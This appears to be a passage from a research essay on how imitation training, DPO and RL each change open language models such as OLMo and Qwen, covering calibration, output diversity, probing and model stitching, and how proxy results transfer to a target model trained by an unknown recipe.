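RL reduced the calibration error in both cases, but perhaps for different reasons. DeepCoder became 11 points more accurate and its error fell by 0.12. If it was overconfident before RL, the accuracy gain would explain nearly all of that drop without any change in its confidence. Skywork became less accurate, so its error probably fell because it stated lower confidence.

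The reluctance to answer factual questions was already absent before RL. This does not show that imitation removed it, because DeepSeek built the distilled 32B model on the base model rather than the instruction-tuned version, so the distilled model may never have learned to decline.

### Families with a checkpoint after every stage

Researchers can use fully open model families to find the stage of training at which a result appears. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes several lines of models built on one base with public training data. The Think line is trained by imitation, then preference training (DPO), then RL, while the RL-Zero line is trained with RL directly from the base. The developers also removed material from the RL data that overlapped with the pretraining data, which guards against the contamination found in Qwen2.5.

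*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured, for 13 of these models, how much repeated answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The Think line lost 62 percent of the base's diversity during imitation and ended with 38 percent of it, while the RL-Zero models kept 93 percent on average. Diversity did not recover when the Think models were made to answer without their long reasoning, so the format of the output was not the cause.

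Unequal training may explain part of the difference between the lines. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models got 49 to 61 percent of problems right with a single answer, compared with 56 percent for the base and 93 percent for Think. The RL-Zero models may have stayed diverse partly because RL had changed them so little. An OLMo Think model is also less independent of the Qwen proxies than its base suggests, because it was trained on solutions by QwQ-32B and R1.

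Interpretability studies of the OLMo checkpoints suggest that later training often changes how a model uses information more than whether it represents it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examined addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after imitation, DPO and RL. Probes recovered the carried digits about equally well after imitation and after RL. But the RL checkpoint's written working led to more correct answers, even when another checkpoint completed it. Manipulating the carry information did not reliably control the output, so the probe results don't show that the model was using that information.

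*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an RL-Zero model over 2,400 steps of training on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59 to 51 percent, while a probe for that information showed no trend. The study notes that the lack of a trend doesn't prove the information stayed constant. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that RL changes a model's output distribution without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

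A common base also makes it easier to locate a change. In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one checkpoint to the later layers of another to see which part produces the change. When both checkpoints come from the same pretrained weights, researchers can join them without an adapter. Laubrock used stitching on OLMo 2 and Apertus, another open family, to study why post-trained models had become worse at detecting whether AI had written a text. The decline appeared with imitation training and lay in the weights of the early layers. For the negated statements, the weights that corrected the answers were in the middle layers.

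Each stage also brings new data, so isolating the effect of the training method requires controlled repeats of a stage, like those in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Findings from OLMo may also be specific to OLMo. Its third-generation base model judged the negated statements perfectly, so the repair that Laubrock found in OLMo 2 could not occur there. *Coopshift* (2026) lists seven model families that each have a base, an imitation-trained and a further trained checkpoint. Researchers could use these to check whether a stage has the same effect on different base models.

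### How a split bears on the target

Suppose the researcher takes the backtracking direction from Qwen2.5-32B and adds it to the activations of each proxy. It has no effect on Qwen2.5-32B itself, just as the Llama direction had none on its own base, but it makes the R1-distilled model backtrack. It also has no effect on Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B. If that last result is real, the distilled model probably learned to use the direction this way by learning to imitate R1's solutions.

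What this predicts for the target depends on how the company trained it. Consider two possible recipes, with illustrative probabilities that the target would respond to the corresponding direction from its own base:

| Result in the proxies | Target trained by RL alone | Target trained by imitation, then RL | Recipe unknown, 80% likely to include imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the distilled model responds | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
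| Only the RL-trained model responds | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Both respond | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The recipe doesn't affect the prediction when both reasoning models respond. When only one responds, learning the recipe would help her more than testing another proxy. If she thought the two recipes equally likely, her probability would be 0.45 whichever model responded, and learning which recipe the company used would move it to 0.2 or 0.7.

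The table is based on the assumption that a model trained by imitation and then RL behaves like a distilled one. QwQ-32B behaved this way in the hybrid experiment, and in the Think line RL restored little of the diversity lost during imitation. But RL did change the calibration of distilled models, so the assumption may hold for some properties and not others. The target may also have gone through a training stage that none of her proxies did, such as DPO, and OLMo could detect injected concepts only after DPO.

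She may be able to infer the recipe from what the company publishes, but the target's text is a poor guide to it. Models can lose much of their diversity through imitation, as the OLMo Think models did, but they can also lose it without imitation. The RL-trained model that Zhang and colleagues studied had no imitation stage and still used only 3.2 different openings in 16 responses, compared with 15.6 for its base model. She also couldn't measure how much diversity the target had lost without its base model.

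Matching the sequence of training stages may not be enough to make a proxy reliable. Laubrock fine-tuned a model with and without 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether news texts were written by AI, keeping the rest of the data the same. The added examples made the model better at judging newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its answers on chat messages, so that it rated human messages as more AI-like than those written by AI. Two companies could follow the same sequence of stages and still produce models that give opposite results because of a few thousand examples that neither has disclosed.
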